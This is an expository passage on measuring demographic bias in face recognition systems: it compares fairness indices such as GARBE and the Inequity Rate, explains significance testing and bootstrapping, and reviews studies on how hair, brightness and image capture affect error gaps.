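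The formula assumes that, within each true group, labelling mistakes are unrelated to recognition errors. This may not hold in practice. If the software tends to label people in dark photographs as Black, and the recognition system also tends to miss matches in dark photographs, the measured FNMR will be higher for Black people even if the true rates are equal.

If researchers know how often the software confuses each pair of groups, and the assumption holds, they can use those figures to estimate the true rates. The estimate is less certain, though, especially when the software confuses groups often. Using better labels is safer. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues obtained sex labels for one collection by running FairFace on several photographs of each person and taking the most common answer. In a check of 500 people, these labels were right more than 99.5% of the time.

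They also measured whether software gives the same person the same label in different photographs. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency, FairFace scored 0.19 for ethnicity on BFW and their best version scored 0.08. Grouping people by skin colour in photographs was much less consistent. The researchers question whether such groups are useful at all if a person's group can change from one photograph to another. Their doubt applies to skin colour estimated from ordinary images, since measuring it with an instrument held to the skin would avoid much of the problem.

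### Groups that combine attributes

Good labels for race and sex can still conceal a gap if the tester looks at one attribute at a time. Suppose these are the FMRs per 10,000 pairs yoked by both, with equal numbers of pairs in each cell:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Group B | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Neither race nor sex shows a gap on its own, but women in group B have five times as many false matches per comparison as women in group A. Real gaps are seldom hidden this completely. More often, the disadvantages add up. For example, Öztürk and colleagues cite work by Sarridis and colleagues in which subgroups such as older African women had higher error rates.

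According to Cavazos and colleagues, a 2016 comparison by El Khiyari and Wechsler found that accuracy was highest for middle-aged white men and lowest for young Black women. Grother and colleagues discount that study because El Khiyari and Wechsler used inaccurate algorithms, compared groups at equal false match rates and did not report how they had paired strangers. Without the threshold and the pairing method, a reader can't tell whether young Black women had more false matches, more missed matches or both at a setting an operator would use.

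Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. NIST's two sexes, five age bands and 24 countries make 240 groups, which is manageable with 195 billion comparisons. With only a few thousand people, many of those groups would be almost empty, and some of the gaps between them would be due to chance. A tester with limited data therefore has to choose a few combinations in advance, preferably those that raise concern because of earlier studies or the intended use.

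## Measuring the size of a gap and ruling out chance

After a tester chooses a threshold, a set of face pairs and a list of groups, the test produces a table of error rates, usually one false match rate (FMR) and one false non-match rate (FNMR) per group. A table for fifty groups is hard to take in, so many studies reduce it to one number. There are many ways to calculate that number, and they can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Part of any measured gap may also be due to chance, because every test uses a limited number of people.

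### Difference and ratio

The two simplest measures are the difference between two error rates and their ratio. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared them using results that Wu and Bowyer had published for five algorithms. Two of the algorithms missed these shares of mated pairs of Asian faces:

| | Women | Men | Difference | Ratio |
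|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 35.00% | 20.22% | 14.78 points | 1.73 |
| Algorithm 5 | 10.00% | 3.22% | 6.78 points | 3.11 |

Algorithm 5 has less than half the difference but nearly twice the ratio. It also misses fewer matches for both sexes, so an agency that chose the smaller ratio would get a worse system for both. For white faces, the algorithm with the smallest ratio of the five had the largest difference, and the one with the smallest difference had the largest ratio.

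The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. The share of pairs matched correctly is 1.23 times as high for men as for women with algorithm 1, and 1.08 times as high with algorithm 5. Algorithm 5 therefore has the smaller ratio for successes, even though it has the larger one for failures. The difference between men's and women's rates is the same size whichever one counts.

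Reporting a gap in false match rates (FMRs) as a difference makes it look negligible. FMRs of 1 and 5 in 10,000 differ by only 0.04 percentage points, but over a million comparisons in each group that means 400 extra false matches. The ratio of five is harder to overlook, though it doesn't show whether either rate is high enough to matter. Reporting both error rates is safest, because readers can then work out the difference and the ratio themselves.

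### The number of people needed to detect a gap

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose a third measure, the sample size that a tester would need to detect the gap. A gap that shows up in a small sample counts as a large bias. For error rates ε₁ and ε₂, the number needed in each group is

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂)]²

The published figures correspond to z values of 1.645 and 1.282, which give a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test and a 90% chance of detecting a real gap. The arcsine and square root stretch the scale near zero, where a given difference is easier to detect. Detecting algorithm 1's gap takes 154 people per group and detecting algorithm 5's takes 214, so algorithm 5 is less biased by this measure.

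| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | N per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | undefined | 42 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | 2 | 88 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2 | 463 |

As errors become rarer, a fixed difference between two error rates counts as more bias, and a fixed ratio between them counts as less. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues see this as an advantage because the ratio is unstable when both rates are close to zero. They describe N as how much an algorithm can be used before its bias becomes detectable.

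N therefore measures how easily a gap can be detected, which can be very different from how much harm it does. By the same formula, detecting a gap between error rates of 1% and 5% takes about 270 people per group, while detecting one between rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000 takes about 28,000 comparisons per group. By this measure, the second gap is about a hundred times less serious. That may be reasonable for missed matches at an office door, but in a search of a large gallery, those rates would produce many false matches.

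### Three indices for many groups

Most tests involve more than two groups and both kinds of error. The three best-known summary indices combine all of these rates, using a weight α between 0 and 1 for false matches and 1 − α for missed matches. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel's Fairness Discrepancy Rate uses the largest differences:

Fairness Discrepancy Rate = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

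A value of 1 means that all groups have equal error rates. The Inequity Rate, which NIST scientists proposed in 2021, uses the largest ratios. Its value for equal error rates is also 1, but higher values mean more inequality:

Inequity Rate = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

Howard and colleagues added the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It uses the Gini coefficient, with which economists measure inequality of income. For n groups with error rates x₁ to xₙ and an average rate of x̄,

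G(x) = n / (n − 1) × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of groups. G is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors.

The following invented systems differ only in group C's FMR, which is ten times as high in the second. All three indices use α = 0.5.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FMR per 10,000 in groups A, B, C | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 50 |
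| FNMR in groups A, B, C | 1%, 2%, 3% | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Inequity Rate | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| GARBE | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate falls only slightly, by the same amount as it would have if group C's FNMR had risen from 3% to 3.45%. At the usual thresholds, false matches are far rarer than missed matches, so differences in FMR are tiny compared with differences in FNMR.

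### How the indices behaved on 126 algorithms

Howard and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by calculating the indices for 126 algorithms. They copied the error rates by hand from results NIST published in 2019, which tested each algorithm at one threshold on mugshots of eight demographic groups. Over 95% of the Fairness Discrepancy Rates fell between 0.9 and 1. False matches typically contributed half of the measured gap only when α reached 0.99. An operator who set α to 0.5, intending to give both errors equal weight, would in effect measure only missed matches.

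The Inequity Rate spread the algorithms out better, from 2.4 to 26.4 at equal weights, but it has no upper limit and can't be calculated if any group has no errors. GARBE ranged from 0.165 to 0.618. From these results, Howard and colleagues drew up three criteria for a usable index:

- Both kinds of error should contribute in an intuitive way at ordinary weights and realistic error rates.
- The scale should have recognisable reference points, such as a minimum and a maximum.
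- The index should be calculable when a group has no errors.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate fails the first criterion, the Inequity Rate fails the other two, and GARBE meets all three. GARBE's result is slightly less impressive because the same researchers wrote the criteria and designed the measure. GARBE is also undefined when no group has any errors, because the Gini coefficient becomes zero divided by zero.

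False matches also tend to count for more than missed matches in GARBE, even when the two are weighted equally (α = 0.5). The median Gini coefficient was 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for missed matches, so false matches typically make up about two thirds of the total.

Howard and colleagues also warn that a tester can lower the Gini coefficient by merging groups. In their example, groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a coefficient of 0.25, which falls to 0 when the first two merge into one group with 10 errors. However, the example uses counts, while GARBE uses rates. If the three numbers were rates, merging the first two groups would leave their rate at 5 and raise the coefficient to 0.33. Other mergers can still lower the coefficient when rates are used. For example, groups with FNMRs of 1%, 9% and 5% have a coefficient of 0.53. If the first two groups have equal numbers of people, merging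 them gives two groups at 5% and a coefficient of 0.

A system that rejects every pair has equal error rates in all groups but is useless. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend considering fairness and accuracy together, and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both. This reduced the 126 algorithms to nine. One of the nine missed about 0.22% of mated pairs and had a GARBE of 0.54, while another missed 0.38% and had a GARBE of 0.37. Choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for equality.

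### Groups in the middle and groups that are all badly served

In *Sum of Group Error Differences*, Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024) simulated systems with four groups to see what the indices miss. In three of the simulations, they set the groups' false match rates in the ratios 1:1:2:5, 1:1:3:5 and 1:1:5:5. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate and the Inequity Rate did not change across the three, because both use only the highest and lowest rates. GARBE rose from 0.079 to 0.091 and then 0.101 as the third group's rate increased.

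But GARBE gave the same value, 0.076, to a system with one high-error group (1:1:1:5) and a system with three (1:5:5:5). It was also 0 whenever all four groups had equal error rates, even if those rates were high. The simulations are small, with a base rate of 0.1% and 3,000 non-mated pairs producing about three false matches per group. However, these limitations follow from the formulas, not from the simulated data.

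To avoid them, Elobaid and colleagues compare each group with the system's overall error rates:

Group error difference = |1 − FMR of the group / overall FMR| + |1 − FNMR of the group / overall FNMR|

The average over all groups rises when a system is inaccurate for every group. The overall FMR includes the easier pairs from different groups, so it is usually lower than the FMR within any group. As a result, the average was 0.24 even for four groups with identical error rates. Elobaid and colleagues say this may be useful under some definitions of fairness. However, the average seems a poor measure of demographic bias, because an inaccurate system can score worse even when it treats every group alike.

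### Indices that compare all the scores

Some researchers avoid the choice of threshold by comparing the groups' whole score distributions. Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, object that an index based on errors depends on only the few pairs that the system got wrong. Their Separation Fairness Index takes z, the distance between the average mated and average non-mated score in each group, and measures how much it varies across K groups:

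Separation Fairness Index = 1 − (2 / K) × Σ |zᵢ − average z|

The index does not detect a simple shift in scores. The invented system in the first section gets a perfect 1 because the distance is 0.50 in both groups, even though there is a gap in false matches.

Solano, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Tails when Comparing Distributions*, tried to combine the two approaches in a newer proposal, the Comprehensive Equity Index. They split each group's scores into the tail, where errors occur, and the centre. They then measure how far each part departs from the average of all groups:

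Sᵢ = w_tail × D(tail of group i, average tail) + w_centre × D(centre of group i, average centre)

Comprehensive Equity Index = 1 − (largest Sᵢ) / log₂ K

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. In the standard version, the tail is the most extreme 5% of scores and has a weight of 0.8. Testers calculate the index separately for mated and non-mated pairs. An index of 1 means the groups' distributions are the same.

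The researchers tested their index on artificial scores. When they lengthened one group's non-mated tail, which adds false matches, the Gini coefficient for false matches rose to 0.30 and their index fell to 0.54. When they shifted the centres of the distributions and left the tails mostly unchanged, the Gini coefficient was only 0.04, but their index fell further, to 0.30. The case with the smaller gap in errors was therefore less fair by the new index, even though the index weights the tails heavily. A developer looking for hidden differences might want that sensitivity, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how often the system wrongly matches people.

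### Recent results on indices that disagree

Öztürk and colleagues calculated four indices of inequality in false matches for eight general-purpose and specialised AI models. On IJB-C, a research collection of photographs and video frames, the most accurate model had the smallest difference between ethnic groups, 2.0 points, but two less accurate models had lower Gini coefficients (0.059 and 0.064, compared with 0.092 for the most accurate model). On the RFW benchmark, the model with the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.020, had an equal error rate of 49%, which is about the same as guessing, and a model that guesses is wrong equally often in every group.

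At an overall FMR of 0.1%, the ratio of the highest to the lowest ethnic group's FMR on IJB-C was infinite for every model that could reach that setting. Three of the four groups had only 670 to 800 comparisons each, so the expected number of false matches in each was below one. NIST's revised Inequity Rate also became infinite, although it is steadier because it divides the highest rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates instead of by the lowest rate.

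The Gini coefficient reached 0.75 for two models. This is the highest possible value with four groups, because Öztürk and colleagues leave out the factor n / (n − 1). Howard and colleagues' version would have given 1 for the same data, so readers can't compare Gini coefficients from different papers without checking the formula.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* introduces an index of how much fairness measures disagree. It averages the differences between the measures' results for the same groups, in both value and rank, and 0 means perfect agreement. Two face recognition networks scored between 0.99 and 1.14, which the paper interprets as substantial disagreement. However, in the paper's example table, the four groups have the same order from best to worst on accuracy and both error rates. The high scores may come partly from ranking accuracy and errors in opposite directions. With that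 table's figures, the index is about 0.9 if high accuracy is treated as equivalent to high error, but about 0.02 if accuracy is first converted to an error rate.

The paper is more useful as a warning about chance. Its four groups are based on the first letter of people's names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z), not demographics, yet the false positive rate in the table doubles from 5% for A to F to 10% for S to Z. Nobody would take this as evidence of bias against people whose names start with S, but the same figures could easily pass for evidence of bias if the groups had racial labels.

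Industry testers have reached a similar conclusion about relying on one index. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 measures and recommends choosing one based on the type of bias being assessed. In October, Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026) summarised that research as showing that no single measure is reliable.

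### What the international standard leaves open

ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, the testing standard that recommends one threshold for all groups, specifies that testers should report differences and ratios in FMR and FNMR for each group but does not prescribe a single index, according to Öztürk and colleagues. Two laboratories can therefore both follow the standard but report different headline figures.

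The standard also allows testers to compare groups with a fixed benchmark. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, chose this option for its face verification programme because the programme tests as few as 50 people per group. It groups people by skin tone, age and gender, and sets the benchmark for false rejections at 6%. The Alliance used simulations to choose a figure that would give a product less than a 5% probability of failing by chance.

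A test that avoids false alarms with such small groups will miss many real gaps. By Ivrissimtzis and colleagues' formula, detecting a gap between rejection rates of 2% and 6% takes about 380 people per group. Even if none of 50 people in a group fails, the group's true failure rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The bias test also leaves out false matches, so the certificate doesn't show that false match rates are equal across groups.

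### Value judgements inside the formulas

Every index rests on assumptions about which inequalities matter, and a reader who sees only the result can't tell what they were.

| Index | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Sample size N | A gap between rare errors matters less than an equally large ratio between common ones |
| Fairness Discrepancy Rate (α = 0.5) | A one-point gap in false matches matters as much as a one-point gap in missed matches |
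| Inequity Rate | Only the best-served and worst-served groups matter, and a doubling matters equally at any error rate |
| GARBE | Every group matters equally, whatever its size, and equally bad service is perfectly fair |
| Comprehensive Equity Index | Unequal scores matter even when they don't change any decisions |

The weight α should depend on how much each type of error harms people, but researchers often set it to 0.5 as though that were neutral. Reporting false matches and missed matches separately makes the weight unnecessary.

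None of the three weighted indices shows which group is worse off. In one of the previous section's invented systems, group B had 3.1 times as many false matches per comparison as group A, and group A had 2.2 times as many missed matches as group B. The Inequity Rate is about 2.6, and it would be the same if group B had the higher rate for both errors, although that system would be much easier to call biased against B.

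How much weight to give small groups is also a judgement. Kotwal and Marcel suggest a version of their index that gives the most weight to groups with half of an equal share of the data. With four groups, a group that makes up 12.5% of the test data gets a weight of 2.0 before scaling, compared with 1.6 for one that makes up 25%. The weight falls again for very small groups, because a few people may not represent the rest of their group. This compromise is sensible, but a different weighting curve would be just as easy to defend.

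### Testing whether a gap could be chance

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people in group A fail to match, and 20 of 1,000 people in group B. The FNMRs are 1% and 2%, so group B's rate is twice as high. The usual test divides the difference by the amount that it would typically vary by chance if the true rates were equal:

z = (p_B − p_A) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p is the combined failure rate, 1.5%, and z is 1.84. If both groups had the same true rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 7% of tests (a p-value of 0.07). Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this doubling is not significant.

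The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap twice as large as the measured one. The lack of statistical significance therefore doesn't show that the groups have equal rates. A test would need about 3,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a true doubling from 1% to 2%.

Summary indices make the problem worse because chance can only push them away from perfect equality. Suppose eight groups have the same FMR, and a test of equal size in each group produces ten false matches per group on average. By chance, the highest count will typically be around 15 and the lowest around 6, a ratio of 2.5, even though the system has no gap. If a study reports an index without a margin of error, readers cannot rule out chance as the explanation.

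### Why the number of pairs can mislead

The test above assumes that results are independent, but results from the same person usually are not. Ten photographs of one person form 45 mated pairs, and each photograph appears in nine of them, so if one is blurred, all nine of its pairs may fail together. Non-mated pairs are not independent either. Single photographs of 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, and each photograph appears in 999 of them, so one face that resembles many others can cause a large share of the false matches.

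Suppose the 1,000 results per group in the previous example came from 100 people with ten attempts each. One person in group A fails all ten times, and so do two people in group B. The FNMRs are still 1% and 2%, and a test that counts attempts still gives a p-value of 0.07. A test that counts people gives about 0.56, because one extra person accounts for the whole gap.

Michael Schuckers and colleagues developed a method that keeps each person's results together. It also deals with multiple comparisons. If a tester checks 13 groups at the 5% level, and the checks are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one will look unusual when no real gap exists. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, describe the procedure as follows:

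1. Calculate the overall error rate and the rate in each group.
2. Draw people at random from the test until the sample is as large as the original. The same person can come up more than once, and brings along all of their results and group labels.
3. Recalculate each group's error rate and note how far it has moved from its original value.
4. Record the largest of these movements across all groups.
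5. Repeat the draw 1,000 times and choose a margin that the largest movement seldom exceeds.
6. Flag any group whose original rate differs from the overall rate by more than the margin.

Statisticians call this resampling bootstrapping. Using the largest movement corrects for the number of groups, because the margin has to cover whichever group happens to vary most.

### Remote identity checks by the US government

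Fatima and colleagues applied the method in a study with the US General Services Administration, which provides services to the rest of the federal government. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for five commercial products. The researchers hid the products' names and counted how often each rejected a genuine person.

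| Product | Rejected overall | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ± 4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ± 7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ± 4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (lower) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ± 5.5 points | Black people and people with the darkest skin (higher) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ± 8.2 points | None |

The finding about Dingo is strong evidence of a real gap, because the margin already allows for 13 groups. It doesn't show that Dingo's face recognition was at fault, because a product could also reject people over a problem with the identity card, the photograph or the check for a live person, and the study had not yet separated those causes. The study also did not measure how often products accepted impostors.

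The results for products with no flagged groups require more caution. Fatima and colleagues describe a product as equitable if every group falls within the margin, but that is easy when the margin is wide. Badger could have rejected 22% of one group, compared with 14.3% overall, without being flagged. Hedgehog rejected more than half of all users and still had no group outside its margin.

The margins are wide partly because some groups are small, such as the 576 people with the darkest skin, and all groups share one margin. The researchers note that three other products came close to the upper limit for that group. They also made the margin wider than necessary by using the 97.5th percentile of the largest movements to cover both directions. Those movements already ignored direction, so the 95th percentile would have been enough. A narrower margin might have flagged more groups.

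The results include only people who finished all the checks. Those who gave up may have had more trouble, so the true rejection rates could be higher.

### When a few scores decide the result

A significant result can depend on very few errors, as a fingerprint study shows. The study didn't test faces, but the same statistics apply. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (Godbole, Grosz and colleagues, 2022) tested two fingerprint systems on 15,468 people. The more accurate system correctly matched 99.68% of Black people's mated pairs and 99.47% of white people's. The researchers reported that this gap was significant, but noted that it would no longer be if only 13 of the 9,112 white people's scores moved from below the threshold to above it.

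The number sounds tiny because it is a share of all the scores. The system missed only about 48 matches among white people, so the 13 are more than a quarter of the errors. Any gap in a very accurate system depends on a few failures, and that alone doesn't mean the gap isn't real.

A better reason to doubt this gap is that the test overstated its statistical significance. The researchers drew ten bootstrap samples and found that each group's match rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. That figure already measures the uncertainty in the rate. They then divided its square by ten, as if they were averaging ten independent experiments, although all ten samples came from the same fingerprints. This gave a test statistic of 5.86. Without the division, the statistic is about 1.9, with a p-value of about 0.06. With 1,000 bootstrap samples, their method would have given a statistic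 of nearly 59 from the same data.

The less accurate system matched 94.47% of Black people's pairs and 91.29% of white people's. This gap remains clearly significant after the correction, with a statistic of about 6.7, while the other finding does not. A general remark about outliers could not have shown this difference.

### Significance, size and importance

A p-value depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the gap. If two groups have failure rates of 1% and 2%, the p-value is about 0.07 with 1,000 people per group and less than one in a million with 10,000. With a million people per group, even rates of 1.00% and 1.04% differ significantly, with a p-value of about 0.005. Almost any gap can therefore be statistically significant in a large government collection, while a serious gap can fail to reach significance in a small academic one.

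A gap's importance also depends on how many people use the system and what happens to those it fails. If the failure rate is 1.04% instead of 1.00%, four more people in every 10,000 fail to match. That hardly matters if they can try again, but it may matter if they lose a month's benefits. Conversely, Badger could have rejected 20% of one group without being flagged. Among 100,000 applicants from that group, that would be about 5,700 more rejections than at the product's overall rate.

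## Separating the algorithm from the photographs

A tester who has ruled out chance still doesn't know what caused a gap. Testers measure the FMR and the FNMR by running an algorithm on a particular collection of photographs, and the groups' photographs may differ in lighting, pose, sharpness, hair, make-up or the ages of the people in them. Kotwal and Marcel pointed out that researchers commonly assume there are no such differences. If there are, the gap depends on both the algorithm and the photographs, and the same algorithm could show a smaller, larger or opposite gap on another collection.

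An invented example shows how misleading the overall rates can be:

| | FNMR, well-lit pairs | FNMR, badly lit pairs | Share of pairs badly lit | Overall FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1% | 10% | 40% | 4.6% |
| Group B | 2% | 12% | 10% | 3.0% |

The algorithm misses more of group B's matches in good light and in bad light, yet group A has the higher overall FNMR because so many of its pairs are badly lit. For any group g,

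overall FNMR of g = Σ (share of g's pairs in condition c) × (FNMR of g in condition c)

where the sum runs over all the conditions c. A tester can adjust for lighting by giving both groups the same shares. If half of each group's pairs were badly lit, the FNMRs would be 5.5% for A and 7.0% for B, a gap of 1.5 points. If a tenth were, the gap would be 1.1 points. Even the adjusted gap therefore depends on which mixture of conditions the tester treats as standard.

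Adjusting also requires knowing which conditions matter and measuring them. In a presentation, Sirotin (2021) used height to illustrate the difficulty. If image quality and system performance both change with people's height, a chart of performance against height can't show whether the algorithm or the image quality is responsible.

### Celebrities and athletes

*A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial services from Amazon, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram on two sets of recent photographs from the web. One set showed 80 celebrities and the other came from a list of 2,755 athletes at the Tokyo Olympics. The researchers' software used the services' own scores to work out which images showed the right person, and they spent 200 hours labelling the images by hand to check its results.

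All five services did better on the celebrities, who often pose in good light, than on the athletes, who may be grimacing or wearing goggles. Amazon's and Verigram's services made markedly more errors on Asian women among the celebrities, but the pattern across groups was different among the athletes. Knott and colleagues concluded that it was prudent to assume that the test data were biased. They were less cautious in their abstract, where they listed lower accuracy for Asian women among the biases that the test revealed.

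The caution is justified, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the photographs either. The celebrity groups are based on race and have only ten people each. The athlete groups are based on the region of each athlete's country, and the "Africa" group includes Jamaica, Barbados and the Solomon Islands. Different people, different definitions of the groups and chance could all have changed the pattern.

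The automatic labelling could also hide gaps. It drops a person entirely if the services' scores don't clearly favour one identity, and this removed about 26% of the celebrity images and 57% of the athlete images that the researchers had confirmed by hand. If the services are less accurate for a group, the labelling is presumably more likely to drop its members from the test. The hand-labelled results avoid this problem.

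### Matching for hair and visible face

Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame, working with Michael King at the Florida Institute of Technology, has done much of the research on what causes the gaps. They usually select photographs that are alike in some respect and see how much of a gap remains. Most of these studies use the MORPH mugshots, which have fairly uniform poses, backgrounds and lighting.

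Women usually have higher FMRs and FNMRs than men in these studies. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noticed that the women's images showed less of the face, mainly because hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face. They blanked out areas where fewer than a tenth of the women's images showed any face, then paired each woman's image with the man's image whose visible face area best overlapped hers. This left 4,730 images of each sex for white people and 12,383 of each sex for African Americans.

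In the matched mugshots, women's false non-match rate (FNMR) was as low as men's or slightly lower, and balancing make-up use reduced it further for white women. The gap between women and men in false matches remained. In a separate set of web photographs of Asian celebrities, the gap in FNMR narrowed but did not close.

Facial hair may explain part of that remaining gap. A man with a beard and a man without one look less alike than two clean-shaven men, so beards help an algorithm tell male strangers apart. Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, removed images of people who were bald or had facial hair, then matched women's and men's images by the area that hair covered. They measured the gap with d-prime (d′), here the distance between women's and men's average scores in standard deviations. For the widely used network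 ArcFace, the results were:

| Photographs | Non-mated d′, before | Non-mated d′, after | Mated d′, before | Mated d′, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, white people | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| MORPH, African Americans | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| Notre Dame's own, white people | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

Bhatta and colleagues say the fall in d′ from 0.509 to 0.129 removes about 75% of the gap in false match rates (FMR). But d′ doesn't measure the tails of the score distributions, where false matches occur. If the scores were normally distributed and the threshold gave men an FMR of 1 in 10,000, women's FMR would fall from about 6.6 to 1.7 in 10,000. By the same calculation, white women's FMR in MORPH would fall only from 2.6 to 2.0 in 10,000.

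The near-zero values for mated pairs are limited evidence. The matched white MORPH sample has 684 images of about 500 people of each sex, so it contains few pairs of the same person, and the researchers warn that some of the results may be unreliable. They compared each result with random samples of the same size and judged it very unlikely to be due to chance if it was more than one standard deviation from the random average, but about a third of purely random results are that far away. The mated result for white people in MORPH is 1.6 standard deviations from the average, which is weak evidence. The non-mated result for African Americans is almost 20 standard deviations away, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

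Matching also leaves a fairly unusual group of men. The software detected facial hair in 90% of Black men's images and 70% of white men's. When 100 clean-shaven images from each group were checked, it had wrongly detected facial hair in 68 of the Black men's and 19 of the white men's. A tool for removing differences between groups can therefore have its own demographic differential.

Albiero and colleagues instead attributed women's higher FMR to women's faces being inherently more alike. They grouped similar faces with a clustering program and found that women's faces merged into clusters sooner than men's. However, the program used the recognition networks' own embeddings. A network that gives different women similar embeddings will produce both early clusters and false matches, whatever the women look like. The result therefore shows that the networks' embeddings of women are more alike,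 but it doesn't show that the faces are.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), an overview of the two universities' work, describes a more direct test with three-dimensional scans. Balancing women and men on the variation in face height, or on width-to-height ratio, had no noticeable effect on the gap. Wider and narrower faces did not get clearly different scores either, though subtler differences in shape might still matter.

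### Matching for brightness

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, studied how bright the skin appears in the MORPH images. The images of African Americans were darker on average and varied more in brightness. The best results came from a middle range of brightness, which included 62% of white men's images and 59% of white women's, but only 24% of Black men's and 28% of Black women's.

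The researchers divided the images into five levels of exposure and ran ArcFace and a commercial product on them, each at the threshold that gave white men a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Two underexposed or two overexposed faces were more likely to produce a false match than two well-exposed ones, probably because an image that is too dark or too bright contains less detail. With ArcFace, the false match rate for white men was about 1 in 10,000 when both images were in the middle level and 2.6 in 10,000 when both were strongly overexposed.

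Exposure did not explain the gaps between groups, though. These are the FMRs per 10,000 pairs when both images were in the middle level:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 33 |
| Commercial product | 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

With ArcFace, Black women had 34 times the FMR of white men even in well-exposed pairs. Black women's FMR was about 33 in 10,000 both in those pairs and when averaged over all the exposure levels that Wu and colleagues report, so leaving out the badly exposed images hardly changes the gap. One reason is that a dark image and a bright image of two strangers rarely match, which offsets the extra false matches between two dark images. The middle exposure level covers 70% of all images, so matching images more closely on exposure might still reveal some effect.

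The table also shows how much the algorithm matters. On the same photographs, ArcFace produced almost four times as many false matches per comparison for Black men as for white men, while the commercial product produced about a third as many for Black men as for white men. Nobody outside the company knows why, because its training data are secret.

Brightness explains more of the gap in missed matches. In MORPH, white women's mated pairs score about 0.52 standard deviations lower than Black women's, so white women are at a disadvantage here. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 pairs from each group in which the two images were almost equally bright, and the difference fell to 0.28. In another test, they used only images whose brightness values had several peaks, which excluded many overexposed images of white women, and the difference fell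 to about 0.22. Both groups' average scores rose in both tests.

A third test, which matched the full range of brightness values across the groups, gave a smaller improvement. It reduced the distance to about 0.36, and matching brightness more closely did not reduce it further. Poor exposure therefore seems to cause part of this gap, perhaps half. This fits a remark in NIST's 2022 report, quoted by Wu and colleagues, that missed matches are largely due to poor photographs.

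Skin tone differs from brightness, since a light-skinned person can look dark in a bad photograph. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested whether darker skin itself causes false matches by looking only at Black men in MORPH. They took pairs of photographs of different people and compared the pairs most likely to produce false matches with pairs from the middle of the score range. If dark skin were a major cause, it should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs, but the distribution of skin tones was nearly the same in both sets. This is evidence against the common claim that errors simply increase with darker skin, though the test can't rule out an effect in other groups or with other cameras.

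Matching deals with one or two conditions at a time. In *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics*, Atzori, Fenu and Marras (2022) used regression to relate the errors of ten networks to more than 20 characteristics, including age, facial hair, make-up, head position and blur. They found that error rates were related to characteristics other than sex and ethnicity, and that some trends for a single attribute disappeared or reversed when they combined attributes. They used the threshold at which both error rates are equal. Even the best network had error rates of about 3% there, so the results may not apply at the much stricter thresholds operators use.

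### Changing the camera

Deliberately changing image conditions is a more convincing way to test their effect. In *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) studied 11 commercial systems that photographed volunteers at an event run by the US Department of Homeland Security. They used the same matching algorithm on all the photographs, so differences between the systems' results had to come from how the systems captured the images.

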